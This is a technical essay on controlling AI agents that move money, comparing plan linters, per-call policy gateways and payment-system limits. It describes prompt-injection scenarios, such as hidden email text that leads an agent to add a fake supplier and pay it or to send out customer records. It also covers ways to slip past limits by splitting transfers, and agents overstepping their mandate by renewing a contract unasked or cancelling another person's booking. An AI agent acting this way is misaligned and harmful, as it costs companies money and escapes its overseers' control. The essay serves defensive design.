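These designs assume that the request is trustworthy. That is reasonable when a support worker types "refund this customer", but if an agent plans directly from a customer's email, the customer may be an attacker who can manipulate the plan from the start. The protection also weakens if the agent revises its plan after reading new data. An allowlist still helps in these cases, because the linter refuses an unlisted tool whatever led the planner to include it.

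### A verdict that an auditor can repeat

An auditor with a copy of the plan and the policy can rerun the linter months later and get the same verdict. Tsai and Chung chose OPA partly because an outside auditor can run their rules without installing the rest of their software. A language model judging the same plan twice may give a different answer the second time.

A repeatable verdict can still be wrong, as when the finance policy blocks the $500 refund because a tool name doesn't match. But the auditor can at least find the line in the policy that caused the error so that it can be corrected, whereas there might be no such line if a language model had refused the refund.

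### Why this check comes before other controls

The check takes little time or computing power. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends a verifier between the planner and the executor. This could be a person, another language model, a smaller rule-based model or a program that analyses the plan without running it. Comparing four tool names with a list of five requires neither a person nor a call to a model, so a team can check every plan this way and have its reviewers read only the plans that pass.

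The linter can also easily check whether a tool such as `payments.transfer` is on the list, and a persuasive email doesn't change the result. It doesn't have to judge whether a customer's complaint is sincere or an invoice looks forged, which is difficult for people and models alike.

An allowlist also leaves less for later controls to catch, though how much less depends on the agent. If an agent only reports balances, the team can allow it only read tools. It then can't make payments, so the team doesn't need limits on amounts or payees. A refund agent needs a tool that moves money, so the team still needs those limits. But the team no longer has to worry about the agent changing suppliers' details or incorporating a company, which Stripe's server also helps agents do.

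*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes controls outside the model as "the starting point for agentic security". These controls apply fixed rules about which tools an agent can use, what it can do with them and what data it can reach. The principle covers checks on a plan before it runs, though AWS itself applies it to individual tool calls.

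### Where the SANS and AWS guidance puts the refusal

In September 2026 Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance for companies that run agents as a chapter of an eBook on cloud security. They wrote it with three AWS security specialists. AWS's *Agentic security* describes it as a framework for securing agents across large companies.

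Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance that calls default denial "at the tool invocation layer" the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. At this layer, where the agent asks for a tool to run, a policy engine evaluates each call. The guidance names Cedar and OPA as suitable engines.

The guidance therefore strongly supports refusing whatever the policy does not permit, but it does not recommend doing so for a whole plan in advance. A company that runs a plan linter would be following the guidance only if it also checked each call, and it could use the same list for both.

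The guidance also warns against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can follow hidden instructions in an email and send customer records to whoever wrote them. Giving each agent its own allowlist is a simple way to prevent any one agent from having all three. For instance, the agent that reads customers' emails might have no tool for sending email.

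### Oracle's check between planning and execution

Oracle has published a design that puts the check closer to where a plan linter would be, in a "policy component" between the AI that plans and the systems that carry out the plan. Oracle's main example is an agent that cleans up unused servers, but it also lists financial approvals as a possible use.

Most of the work happens before any agent runs. A policy owner writes a rule in ordinary language, such as a ban on deleting production servers without an approved change request. A language model can translate it into a candidate rule in a formal language. Other software then checks the syntax and checks for rules that conflict, rules that can never apply and cases that no rule covers. The owner reviews and approves the result.

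When an agent proposes a plan, the component converts each operation into structured facts, including the type of action, who requested it and whether anyone has approved it. A decision engine compares these facts with the approved rules and returns ALLOW or DENY, with the rule that applied and the reason. No language model takes part in this decision. The system can record the verdict, policy version and time for a later audit.

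Unlike a linter, Oracle's design may refuse only the operation that fails the check. The execution system does not submit that operation, but Oracle does not say that the rest of the plan stops too. The refund plan could then send the money and skip the database update. A finance team that adopted the design would have to add a rule that one DENY stops every step. Oracle presents the design as a conceptual architecture and gives no test results.

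### Lists that block legitimate work

An allowlist will sometimes refuse a harmless plan, and checking whole plans makes this worse because one unlisted tool stops every other step. This delays legitimate work, and OpenAI warns that controls which make such work difficult can push users towards less governed alternatives. For example, a support worker whose agent keeps refusing refunds may start using a different agent that has no policy.

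Supporters of allowlists can reply that this kind of mistake is visible and usually takes one line to fix. But every refusal creates pressure to add a tool and none to remove one, so a list that starts short may end up permitting almost everything. A team can limit this by recording who asked for each tool and removing those that no recent plan has used.

More detailed checks can also help the agent repair a rejected plan. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system whose plans can branch, so an agent can look up a booking and then choose between cancelling it and declining. Before any tool runs, a verifier checks every branch against the company's rules. In one example, the plan checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours but not whether any of the flights has already taken place. The verifier rejects the plan and reports the problem to the planner, which then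 repairs the plan.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. Soteria completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as the best comparison method, and it broke none of the rules. The other methods followed the rules at most 93% of the time.

The result is evidence that checking plans in advance need not reduce useful work, but it doesn't test a plan linter alone. Soteria also checks each tool call at run time and blocks any that would break a rule, which is enough to explain the perfect record. The verified plan helps the agent finish the task, because the agent can look there for another route when Soteria blocks a call. People also had to review the rules for each subject area, and the rules were much more detailed than a list of tool names.

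CaMeLoT does not calculate how many times a loop will run, so it accounts for every possibility, including some that could never happen. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that this can block safe plans.

### Prompts and training as alternatives

A company could instead tell the model which tools to avoid, or rely on the model's developer to train it to behave well. Both approaches reduce the number of bad plans without anyone having to maintain a list. A well-trained model could also allow a harmless exception that a fixed rule would block.

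The usual reply, already given for refund limits in a prompt, is that nothing enforces them. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* states that "the prompt is not a perimeter." AWS argues that the model is a poor place for a limit that should never change, because people value agents for adapting to new situations. Oracle's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* states the principle that "an agent never approves its own action."

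Cloudflare, AWS and Oracle sell access-control products, so they benefit from this conclusion. OpenAI sells models, so it has less reason to play down what they can do, yet in its guide it calls instructions alone "a weak defense".

The argument is that a linter with a correct list refuses a forbidden tool in every plan it checks, while training may only make such plans rarer. Suppose training reduced the share of plans with a forbidden payment to one in ten thousand. An agent that writes a thousand plans a day would still propose one about every ten days, and an attacker who found the right wording could make it happen more often.

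Training can help with cases that an allowlist misses. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the rules, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An allowlist that includes the payment tool would let the renewal through. A model with better judgement might stop and ask, though OpenAI also recommends an independent approval step for new commitments.

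## The case for checking each tool call as it is made

A plan linter approves a description of a payment, and a different program may make that payment hours later. The opposing view is that checking the plan is too early and that the policy should be enforced when the tool call executes, because only then are the payee, the amount and the tool all settled. SANS and AWS take this position in their guidance, and Amazon and Microsoft have both built products based on it.

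### Values that do not exist yet

The sample plan on Plan-Lint's PyPI page has two steps. The first reads product numbers and prices from a database, and the second cuts prices by 20%. The plan identifies the products to discount as `${step-001.result.product_id}`, a placeholder for whatever the first step returns. A linter can confirm that 20% is within the policy's 40% limit, but it can't determine which products will get cheaper or how many. In a refund plan, the placeholders might be the account and the amount, the two values a finance team most wants to check.

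Some agents routinely use placeholders. In an example from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), an agent looks up a day's appointments and gets back three, each with a variable name in place of its description. Someone who read the plan beforehand would not have known how many appointments there would be or what their descriptions said.

A linter could refuse any plan with a placeholder in a sensitive position. Glama's *MCP Plan Linter Specification* forbids unresolved variables such as `${VAR_NAME}` in file paths. This rule is reasonable for a programmer who already knows which folder to edit. A finance team that applied it to payments would have to look up every account number and amount before the agent started planning, which is much of the work the team wanted the agent to do.

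The executor replaces the placeholders with actual values before the agent calls the payment tool, so a check at the time of the call can compare `500.00` with the limit.

### Plans that change, and agents without a plan

Suppose the agent looks up an order and finds that the customer has already received half the money back. It should now transfer $250, but the linter approved a plan to transfer $500. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists new observations, failures and delegation as common reasons for an agent to change its plan partway through a long task.

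The same paper calls rechecking the whole plan after every change "a strong baseline" and possibly the right choice for small plans. A refund plan has four steps, so a team can lint each revision. Linting revisions doesn't help with an agent that works in a loop and never writes a plan. The team could lint each call as a one-step plan, but that is the same as checking each call as it is made.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* accepts that a hard-coded workflow removes uncertainty, but says that this defeats the purpose of using a language model. AWS wants agents to be free to adapt within a firm boundary around their tools. It also argues that the check has to be outside the agent because "the LLM's plan is the thing you can't trust". A plan linter is also outside the agent and checks the plan instead of trusting it, so this argument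 counts more against prompts than against linters. But linting a plan assumes that the agent will then follow it.

### The gap between check and use

If a manager approves a plan at nine and the executor runs it at noon, somebody may have edited the plan in between, another agent may have already paid a refund included in it, or the supplier of the payment tool may have changed how the tool works. For instance, if the tool used to read amounts in cents and now reads them in dollars, an approved transfer of 50,000 would send $50,000 instead of $500.

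The sample code on Plan-Lint's home page doesn't check that the plan it executes is the one it validated. The plan has little chance to change in the sample, because execution follows validation almost immediately, but the missing check matters when a team puts a queue or a human approval between the two steps.

Security researchers call this kind of weakness "time of check to time of use". Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied it in agents in *Mind the Gap*. They selected the 66 tasks from AgentDojo (a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks) that needed at least two tool calls and did not involve prompt injection. In 56 of these, an early call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. This counts opportunities, not how often the data would really change or how often an attacker could exploit the weakness.

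In the simulated Slack workspace, an average of 1.7 seconds passed between two such calls, mostly while the model interpreted the first result. Lilienthal and Hong cut this to 0.07 seconds by combining the two tools into one that reads and acts in a single operation. Their other defences were less effective. Rewriting users' prompts reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and an automatic detector caught only 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent itself produced.

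These results also limit the case for per-call checks. Suppose an agent reads an account number and pays that account two seconds later. The policy engine checks the payment using the number the agent read, even if the number in the database has since changed. The check shortens the time between the policy decision and the payment, but the agent may still be acting on old information.

The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found only two papers on the problem. One was by Lilienthal and Hong. The other covered ten open-source agents that use web browsers, where a page can change after the agent plans an action and before it acts.

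### How a gateway decides

In the usual design, the agent has no direct connection to its tools. It sends each call to a gateway, which passes the tool's name, its arguments and the user's identity to a policy engine. Based on the engine's decision, the gateway either forwards the call to the tool or returns an error to the agent. tianpan.co uses the standard security terms "decision point" for the engine and "enforcement point" for the component that acts on its decision.

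AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial version in AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, which uses Cedar. Once a team attaches a policy engine to a gateway, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has a refund rule as its main example, which in simplified form is:

```
permit process_refund
when { username == "John" && amount < 500 }
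```

The rule checks the username in a login token, which the model cannot alter, and the amount in the model's tool call. AWS points out that the rule still holds if the model invents an amount, because the gateway refuses anything outside the limit.

Another of its rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. The engine checks the order date against the clock when the call is made, so it would block a refund that was in time when a manager approved the plan but is now a day late. However, the model supplies the order date as an argument of the tool call, and a wrong date can cause the engine to allow a refund after the deadline.

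When an agent requests the list of available tools, AgentCore's gateway also leaves out any that the policy would always deny. A planner that used this list would be less likely to propose a forbidden step, so a linter would reject fewer of its plans.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, free software under the permissive MIT licence, does a similar job (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft built it because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how an agent finds and calls tools but has no built-in point for checking a call against a policy. The protocol's specification recommends that programs request confirmation before sensitive operations, but most MCP software kits leave this to the application.

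Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, gives the order of the toolkit's standard checks on a call:

1. If the policy requires human approval, refuse the call.
2. If the policy has a list of permitted tools and this tool is not on it, refuse.
3. If the arguments match a forbidden pattern, refuse.
4. If the agent has used up its calls, which by default number ten, refuse.

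A call that passes all four goes ahead. If the engine hits an error while evaluating a policy, it refuses the call. But if nobody has loaded a policy, it allows every call, whereas an AgentCore gateway with an empty policy engine attached would allow none.

These checks are fast. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives a latency of under 0.1 milliseconds for a policy decision and 5 to 50 milliseconds for exchanges between agents on different machines. Both are short compared with the time a model takes to write the call.

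Microsoft ran 60 test prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against an agent restricted only by instructions in its prompt, to show that such instructions are not enough. It reports a violation rate of 26.67%. Microsoft develops the toolkit and ran the test internally, and the result supports any check outside the model, including a plan linter.

### Why the check has to come before execution

Software that monitors every tool call may still be unable to stop one. According to its documentation, Agent Session Manager (ASM), a library for running agents, can compare each tool call with a list of permitted tools, but what it does next depends on which program runs the tool.

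In some configurations, the agent passes the call to its host program, so ASM can block the call before it runs. In others, the AI provider's process runs the tool, and ASM only receives a notice of the call. Raising an error at that point could end the session but could not prevent the call, so ASM records the forbidden tool and lets the session continue. ASM does the same when it has no information about the configuration, to avoid reporting that it enforces a rule when it may be unable to.

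A log entry about a forbidden transfer gives a finance team useful evidence, but the money has already gone. A configuration that only logs forbidden calls and one that blocks them could have identical policy files, so an auditor who read only the file would not know whether any calls were blocked.

A gateway also fails if the agent can go around it. AWS promises enforcement for tool traffic that passes through the gateway. An agent that has the payment company's access key could call the company directly, so the key should be stored where only the gateway can use it. In an example from Rasa, which makes software for building chat assistants, a bank's assistant orders a replacement card, and a gate holds the call until the customer confirms it. The ordering tool itself checks the delivery address, because another program might call the tool without passing through the gate.

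### What a single call does not reveal

Supporters of plan linters reply that a per-call check can stop a refund halfway, after the money has gone. Human approval of individual calls has the same drawback. With *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature of the code-hosting service GitLab, an agent pauses for the user's approval before it changes or deletes anything. If the user rejects the action, the agent may try another approach or stop, but its earlier changes stay in place. Microsoft suggests "compensating actions", which undo earlier steps when a later one fails, though a payment is hard to undo.

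The other reply is that permitted calls can cause harm in combination. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and send Slack messages. It could read the customer list and post it in a public channel, and the toolkit would allow both calls. A simpler example involving money is AWS's refund rule, which permits any refund under $500, so ten refunds of $499 would all pass.

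Cedar cannot count the refunds because its designers deliberately left out anything that depends on stored state, which keeps decisions fast and predictable. In a newer module of Microsoft's toolkit, the Agent Control Specification, a policy can take earlier calls into account, but only if the program running the agent passes them in with each request. The team then has to store that history and decide how far back it goes. If the record restarts with each conversation, ten refunds made in ten separate conversations will not be counted together.

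A plan linter can at least add up the transfers within one plan, if someone writes a rule for it. Microsoft evidently sees value in this. In April 2026 its roadmap included policies for sequences of calls and a feature that lets agents declare what they intend to do so the policy engine can check the plan first, though neither was available yet.

### Binding execution to the approved plan

A team can use both checks if it makes sure that the agent runs the plan the linter approved. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) distinguishes a plan from permission to execute it, and states that a change after approval may require a new policy decision.

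A common way to detect a change is to use a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing one digit of an amount produces a different hash. The program stores the hash when the linter passes the plan, recalculates it just before execution, and stops if the two differ. The plan must first be written in a standard form, because even a harmless reordering of its fields would change the hash.

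*WebAgents* (2026) uses this method in a design for a browser that runs agents. Its "Run Plan" covers the agent's software, the model, the permissions and the approved tools, though not each tool call. If any of these no longer match at execution, the browser refuses to run the agent rather than quietly updating the plan. Microsoft's draft specification recommends a similar check on tools, with a strict mode that blocks any tool without a registered hash. This check could catch the payment tool that switched from cents to dollars, provided the change appears in the part of the tool that the software can read. A supplier can change the code on its own server without changing the published description.

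*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) ties each approval to the hash of one plan, so nobody can reuse it for a different plan. The gateway also records used approvals so that nobody can submit the same one twice. This would prevent a refund from being paid again the next day on the same approval. However, the prototype does not check that the agent's later calls match the plan, so the agent could still make calls that the approved plan did not include.

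Soteria, He and colleagues' system for verifying branching plans, also checks each tool call as the agent makes it. In its strict mode, it blocks any call that the plan does not permit at that point. Suppose a user wants to cancel one booking and look up another. If the agent tries the lookup when the plan has reached the cancellation, strict mode blocks it, even though the lookup is harmless. A looser mode checks the call only against the company's rules and allows it. A finance team might want the strict mode for anything that moves money and the looser one for reading records.

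The team can also use one set of rules for both checks. In a pattern from Plan-Lint, the payment tool turns each incoming request into a one-step plan and lints it immediately before the transfer, when the actual amount is known. This second check must leave out rules about relations between steps. For example, a rule that requires an audit entry after every transfer would reject every one-step plan, because the audit entry is in a different step.

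### One refund through both checks

Suppose a team corrects Plan-Lint's finance policy to permit `payments.transfer` up to $1,000. The team also changes the refund plan so that step 1 reads the refund request and step 2 takes the account and amount from the result.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The linter reads the plan | All four tools are on the list, but the account and amount are placeholders |
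| 9:05 | A manager approves the plan | The program stores hashes of the plan and the tool definitions |
| 12:00 | The executor recalculates the hashes | They match, so execution starts |
| 12:00 | The gateway checks step 1 | The database lookup is permitted and returns account ACC-123 and $500 |
| 12:00 | The gateway checks step 2 | The call matches the approved step and $500 is within the limit |
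| 12:01 | The gateway checks steps 3 and 4 | The email and the database update match the plan |

If the request had been for $5,000, the linter would have passed the plan, but the gateway would have refused step 2. By then the agent would only have read a record, so there would be nothing to undo. The executor would still have to cancel the remaining steps, or the customer would get an email about a refund that never arrived.

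The two checks need the same limit. If the gateway used AWS's refund rule, it would refuse this refund even for John, because the policy requires an amount below 500. The text introducing the rule sets the limit at "$500 or less".

Some errors pass both checks. If another agent pays the same refund request at ten, the plan, the tools and the policy are still unchanged at noon, so the customer is paid twice. Preventing this requires a payment tool of the fused kind that Lilienthal and Hong tested, which would confirm that the request is still open, pay it and mark it as completed in one operation. A refund request in which an attacker has replaced the account number also passes, because the tool is permitted, the step matches the plan and the amount is within the limit. Neither check verifies that ACC-123 belongs to the customer.

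## The case for limits on amounts, payees and duties outside the agent

A plan linter and a gateway can both approve a $500 refund to an attacker's account. On a third view of where control should sit, an agent may well propose a forbidden tool, but misusing permitted tools in this way will cause larger losses. The decisive controls therefore belong in the payment system and the company's approval process, where the agent can't change them.

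In October 2026 PYMNTS attributed the biggest risk to an agent that "does exactly what it has permission to do". A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, draws a similar lesson from a gym in Melbourne, where a man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a class. The booking system did not check who was cancelling a place, so the agent cancelled the booking of the person ahead of him and could not undo it. The equivalent mistake at a stockbroker would be to show an order limit on the customer's screen but not enforce it on the broker's server.

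### Five small transfers instead of one large one

The finance policy in Plan-Lint's documentation limits a transfer to $1,000 and a plan to ten steps. Suppose a team has corrected the tool name so that the limit applies to `payments.transfer`. The linter would then treat these three plans as follows:

| Transfers in the plan | Largest transfer | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | Fails |
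| Five of $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | Passes |
| Ten of $1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | Passes |

The linter checks each amount separately, so it refuses a single $5,000 transfer but passes $10,000 split across ten steps. If a developer splits the refused transfer, as the documentation suggests, the same $5,000 is sent without anyone having authorised it.

A plan can move at most the transfer limit multiplied by the number of steps. If the policy also required an audit entry after each transfer, only five transfers would fit and the maximum would fall to $5,000. Lowering the transfer limit to $100 would cut the maximum for ten transfers to $1,000, but the linter would reject an ordinary $500 refund.

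It is better to add the transfers up, which a Rego rule can do:

```
total := sum([s.parameters.amount |
    some s in input.plan.steps
    s.tool == "payments.transfer"
])

deny contains "plan moves more than $1,000" if total > 1000
```

The square brackets collect the amounts in a list, which keeps repeated values. With curly brackets, Rego would build a set, which keeps only one copy of each value, so five transfers of $1,000 would add up to $1,000 and pass.

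This rule prevents splitting within a plan. But the planner could still write five plans with one transfer each, and the linter would pass all five because it checks one plan at a time.

### A daily limit for each payee

To prevent splitting across plans, the company needs a limit on what each payee receives in a day. Let *L* be the amount the company has already paid the payee today, *S* the total of the new transfers to that payee, and *C* the daily limit. The transfers may go ahead only if:

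*L* + *S* ≤ *C*

Suppose the limit is $2,000 and three plans propose payments to account ACC-123 on the same day:

| Time | New transfer (*S*) | Already paid (*L*) | *L* + *S* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | Allow |
| 11:00 | $800 | $1,000 | $1,800 | Allow |
| 15:00 | $500 | $1,800 | $2,300 | Refuse |

The plan at 15:00 has the smallest transfer of the three and would have passed at 9:00, so nothing in the plan explains the refusal. The linter can calculate *S* from the plan, but *L* comes from the company's ledger of payments.

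A team could give the linter a copy of the ledger along with the policy, since OPA accepts outside data. But the copy would be accurate only at the moment of the check, and another agent might pay the same customer before the plan runs. A gateway checks later, but it counts only the payments that pass through it, so its total will be too low if a clerk pays the same supplier on the bank's website. The limit is most reliable in a payment system that handles every payment, whether an agent or a person requested it.

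Even there, two requests can arrive together. If the ledger shows $1,500 and two agents each ask to pay $400, both requests see a new total of $1,900 and both pass, which takes the real total to $2,300. The payment system has to check the total and record the new payment as one operation:

```
lock the payee's record
paid = today's completed and pending payments to the payee
if paid + amount > daily_limit:   refuse the payment
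else:                             record it as pending
unlock the record
```

The system then sends only payments that the ledger lists as pending. The second request has to wait for the lock, then reads $1,900 and fails.

An attacker with ten accounts can also get around the limit by collecting $2,000 in each, so the company needs a limit on the total paid to all payees as well. An agent could pay $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after, which a limit on payments in any 24-hour period would prevent.

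Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, lists similar measures as possible regulation. They include caps on the number and value of payments from digital wallets that agents control, and a way to flag unusual payments and escalate them for review. The post, which does not represent Bank policy, suggests that regulators could relax such measures if fears about agents prove exaggerated.

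### Dividing one payment among several parties

With a cumulative limit in place, a genuine refund of $5,000 needs further authorisation. The accounting rule of segregation of duties restricts who may give it, because no single party may request, approve and execute the same payment. For example, one clerk adds suppliers to the company's records, a manager approves their invoices and a third person releases the money. A clerk who invents a supplier still has to get a false invoice past the manager.

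An agent that can add suppliers, approve invoices and release payments doesn't have this obstacle. Suppose an email contains hidden text saying that a regular supplier has opened a new subsidiary. The agent adds the subsidiary as a supplier, approves its invoice and releases the payment. All three tools are on the list and the amount is within the limit. PYMNTS warns that such an agent can turn decades of segregation-of-duties controls into "a single attack surface".

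A linter can't enforce segregation of duties if the agent splits those duties across separate plans. The payment system can enforce it by recording who requested and who approved each payment, and refusing to release the money if they are the same. This works only if the agent has its own identity. If it logs in once as the clerk and once as the manager, the system records two parties even though the same agent requested and approved the payment. SC Media recommends that financial systems distinguish the customer, the application and the agent behind an instruction.

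A company could instead divide the jobs among three agents, each with its own allowlist. This limits the damage if one agent malfunctions, but it helps less against an attacker if all three use the same model and read the same email, because text that deceives one may also deceive the others. The approver needs independent information, such as the purchase order and a supplier record that the requesting agent can't edit.

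PYMNTS reports that the same rule is emerging for finance agents. In one arrangement that follows it, the agent requests the payment, a manager approves it and the payment system executes it.

### Approval for one exact payment

A manager's approval protects the company only if the payment that goes out is the one the manager saw. Suppose the system stores the approval as "request REQ-456: approved". The agent could then submit a payment for that request with a different amount or account, and the system would find a valid approval for it. PYMNTS reports that chief financial officers are moving approval outside the agent and binding it to the exact amount, recipient and account. For the refund, the stored approval would look like this:

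| Field | Approved value |
|---|---|
| Request | REQ-456 |
| Amount | $500.00 |
| Recipient | Customer CUST-789 |
| Account | ACC-123 |

The payment system compares all four values with the payment it is about to make and refuses if any of them differs. It needs both the recipient and the account, because if the approval covered only the recipient, the agent could keep the customer's name and replace the account number. The payment system must also accept each approval only once.

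Binding approval to the filled-in values is stricter than storing a hash of the plan, because a manager who approves a plan with placeholders doesn't see where the money will go. The executor has to run the database lookup and fill in the values before it pauses for the manager. The refund therefore waits until the manager is available, and the agent has already started work by then.

A bound approval can still authorize a bad payment if an attacker changed the account number on the refund request before the manager saw it. The manager needs something to compare the number with, such as the account the customer originally paid from.

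Approving every payment also takes time. At two minutes each, 300 payments a day would take a manager ten hours. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on a human for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. A company can set its payment system to send payments below its cumulative limits automatically and hold the rest for a manager.

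### The American rule for stockbrokers

American stockbrokers already have to keep limits of this kind outside the software that writes their orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). It does not apply to ordinary payments, but most of its requirements have a close equivalent there. The left-hand column below follows the rule's wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011).

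| What the rule requires for orders | Equivalent for payments |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset total | A daily limit for each payee and for the company |
| Reject orders of an inappropriate price or size, singly or over a short period | A limit on each transfer and on a burst of transfers |
| Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | One refund for each request |
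| Give access only to people and accounts the broker has approved | Payment access only for approved agents |
| Keep the controls under the broker's direct and exclusive control | Limits that the agent can't change |

A broker may hand some regulatory checks to a customer by written contract, but not the financial limits. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that those controls comply.

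The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a fault in one program cost the firm more than $460 million.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones. An old function in the router had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using the function in 2003, and in 2005 it moved the count to another part of the code without testing whether the old function still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so orders with that setting ran the old function on the eighth server.

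On 1 August 2012 that server kept sending small orders to fill customer orders that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades for over 397 million shares. Knight lost an average of more than $10 million a minute.

The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders would probably have caught few of them. Knight had a limit on the price of each order, but it didn't apply to these because they had arrived before the market opened. The firm needed to track how much it had already traded, just as a payment system needs a ledger to catch five transfers of $1,000 that together exceed a limit.

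Knight also had checks on orders before they reached the router. The 212 customer orders were legitimate, and the fault arose after those checks. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control immediately before orders went to the market, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A plan linter has the same weakness as Knight's early checks. It can correctly pass a plan with one transfer, and a faulty executor can then send that transfer a thousand times.

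Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to any control that could stop orders. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its main monitoring tool relied on staff to watch it and did not display the limits. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new software from the seven working servers, which switched on the old function there too.

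Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The rule was already in force when the fault occurred, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied with it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The case is strong evidence that a limit has to be able to stop the next transaction automatically, but it does not show how often AI agents make mistakes, since the router was conventional software.

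### What supervisors require and what they suggest

Rule 15c3-5 binds brokers whatever software generates their orders, so it would cover an AI agent that trades through a broker's market access. FINRA is the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers, and its *GenAI* states that its rules are technologically neutral and continue to apply when firms use AI. One of them, Rule 3110, requires every member to have a reasonably designed system of supervision.

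FINRA's advice specific to AI agents is not binding. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in its annual report of December 2025. The risks include agents that exceed their authority and reasoning that is hard to trace afterwards. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor what an agent can access, where to place human oversight, how to track the agent's actions and how to restrict them. It leaves the choice of controls to the firm. Ruppert's later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists trade execution among the uses firms are beginning to explore and includes a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements.

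Bruce (2026) reported for Reuters that in April the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the UK financial system as a whole, saw no use of agents that posed a risk on that scale, but warned that the risk could rise rapidly. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* adds that the committee asked the Bank and the FCA to do further work on agents in payments and financial markets. Seers reports that the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient, but that Breeden signalled in a June speech that AI needed its own rules. Neither the committee's request nor the speech imposes new duties on firms.

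Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has published two documents that carry different weight. The first is the July 2026 white paper on checking agents' actions before execution. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that the white paper sets no supervisory expectations and does not predict future policy.

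The second is a set of guidelines on AI risk management, which MAS issued on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle a year later. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) describes the draft as a statement of supervisory expectations. A bank in Singapore therefore has more reason to plan around the guidelines than the white paper, though they are not regulations.

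### What limits on money miss

Supporters of tool lists can reply that limits on amounts and payees restrict only payments. FINRA names the disclosure of sensitive data as a risk of agents, and an agent that emails 10,000 customer records to an attacker makes no payment for those limits to block. If the agent's allowlist has no tool for sending email, the linter rejects the plan. No money moved in the gym case either. A list without the cancellation tool would have protected the other member's place, but it would also have stopped the man from using the agent to cancel his own bookings.

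Limits outside the agent also let through many small errors. Suppose an agent makes 500 refunds a day that should average $80, and the company sets a daily limit of $60,000 to leave room for busy days. If the agent adds $20 to every refund, the daily total rises from $40,000 to $50,000. Each customer's refund is still far below the $2,000 limit and the total is below $60,000, so the company overpays by $10,000 a day until someone compares the refunds with the orders. A patient attacker could take $2,000 on each of 250 working days, or $500,000 in a year.

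An allowlist wouldn't catch these errors either, because a refund agent needs the transfer tool, but it does reduce the number of agents that can make them. If only two of a company's ten agents have a payment tool, managers have fewer requests to approve, and the people who check payments against orders have fewer agents to investigate. If someone puts the transfer tool on the wrong agent's list, the payment system's daily limit still applies, because it doesn't depend on the list.

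## Whether a policy file denies what its author meant to deny

Plan linters, gateways and payment systems apply rules as written, even when the rules are wrong. One policy in Plan-Lint's documentation sets a $10,000 limit on transfers, but its logic allows a transfer of $50,000.

### A $10,000 limit that allows $50,000

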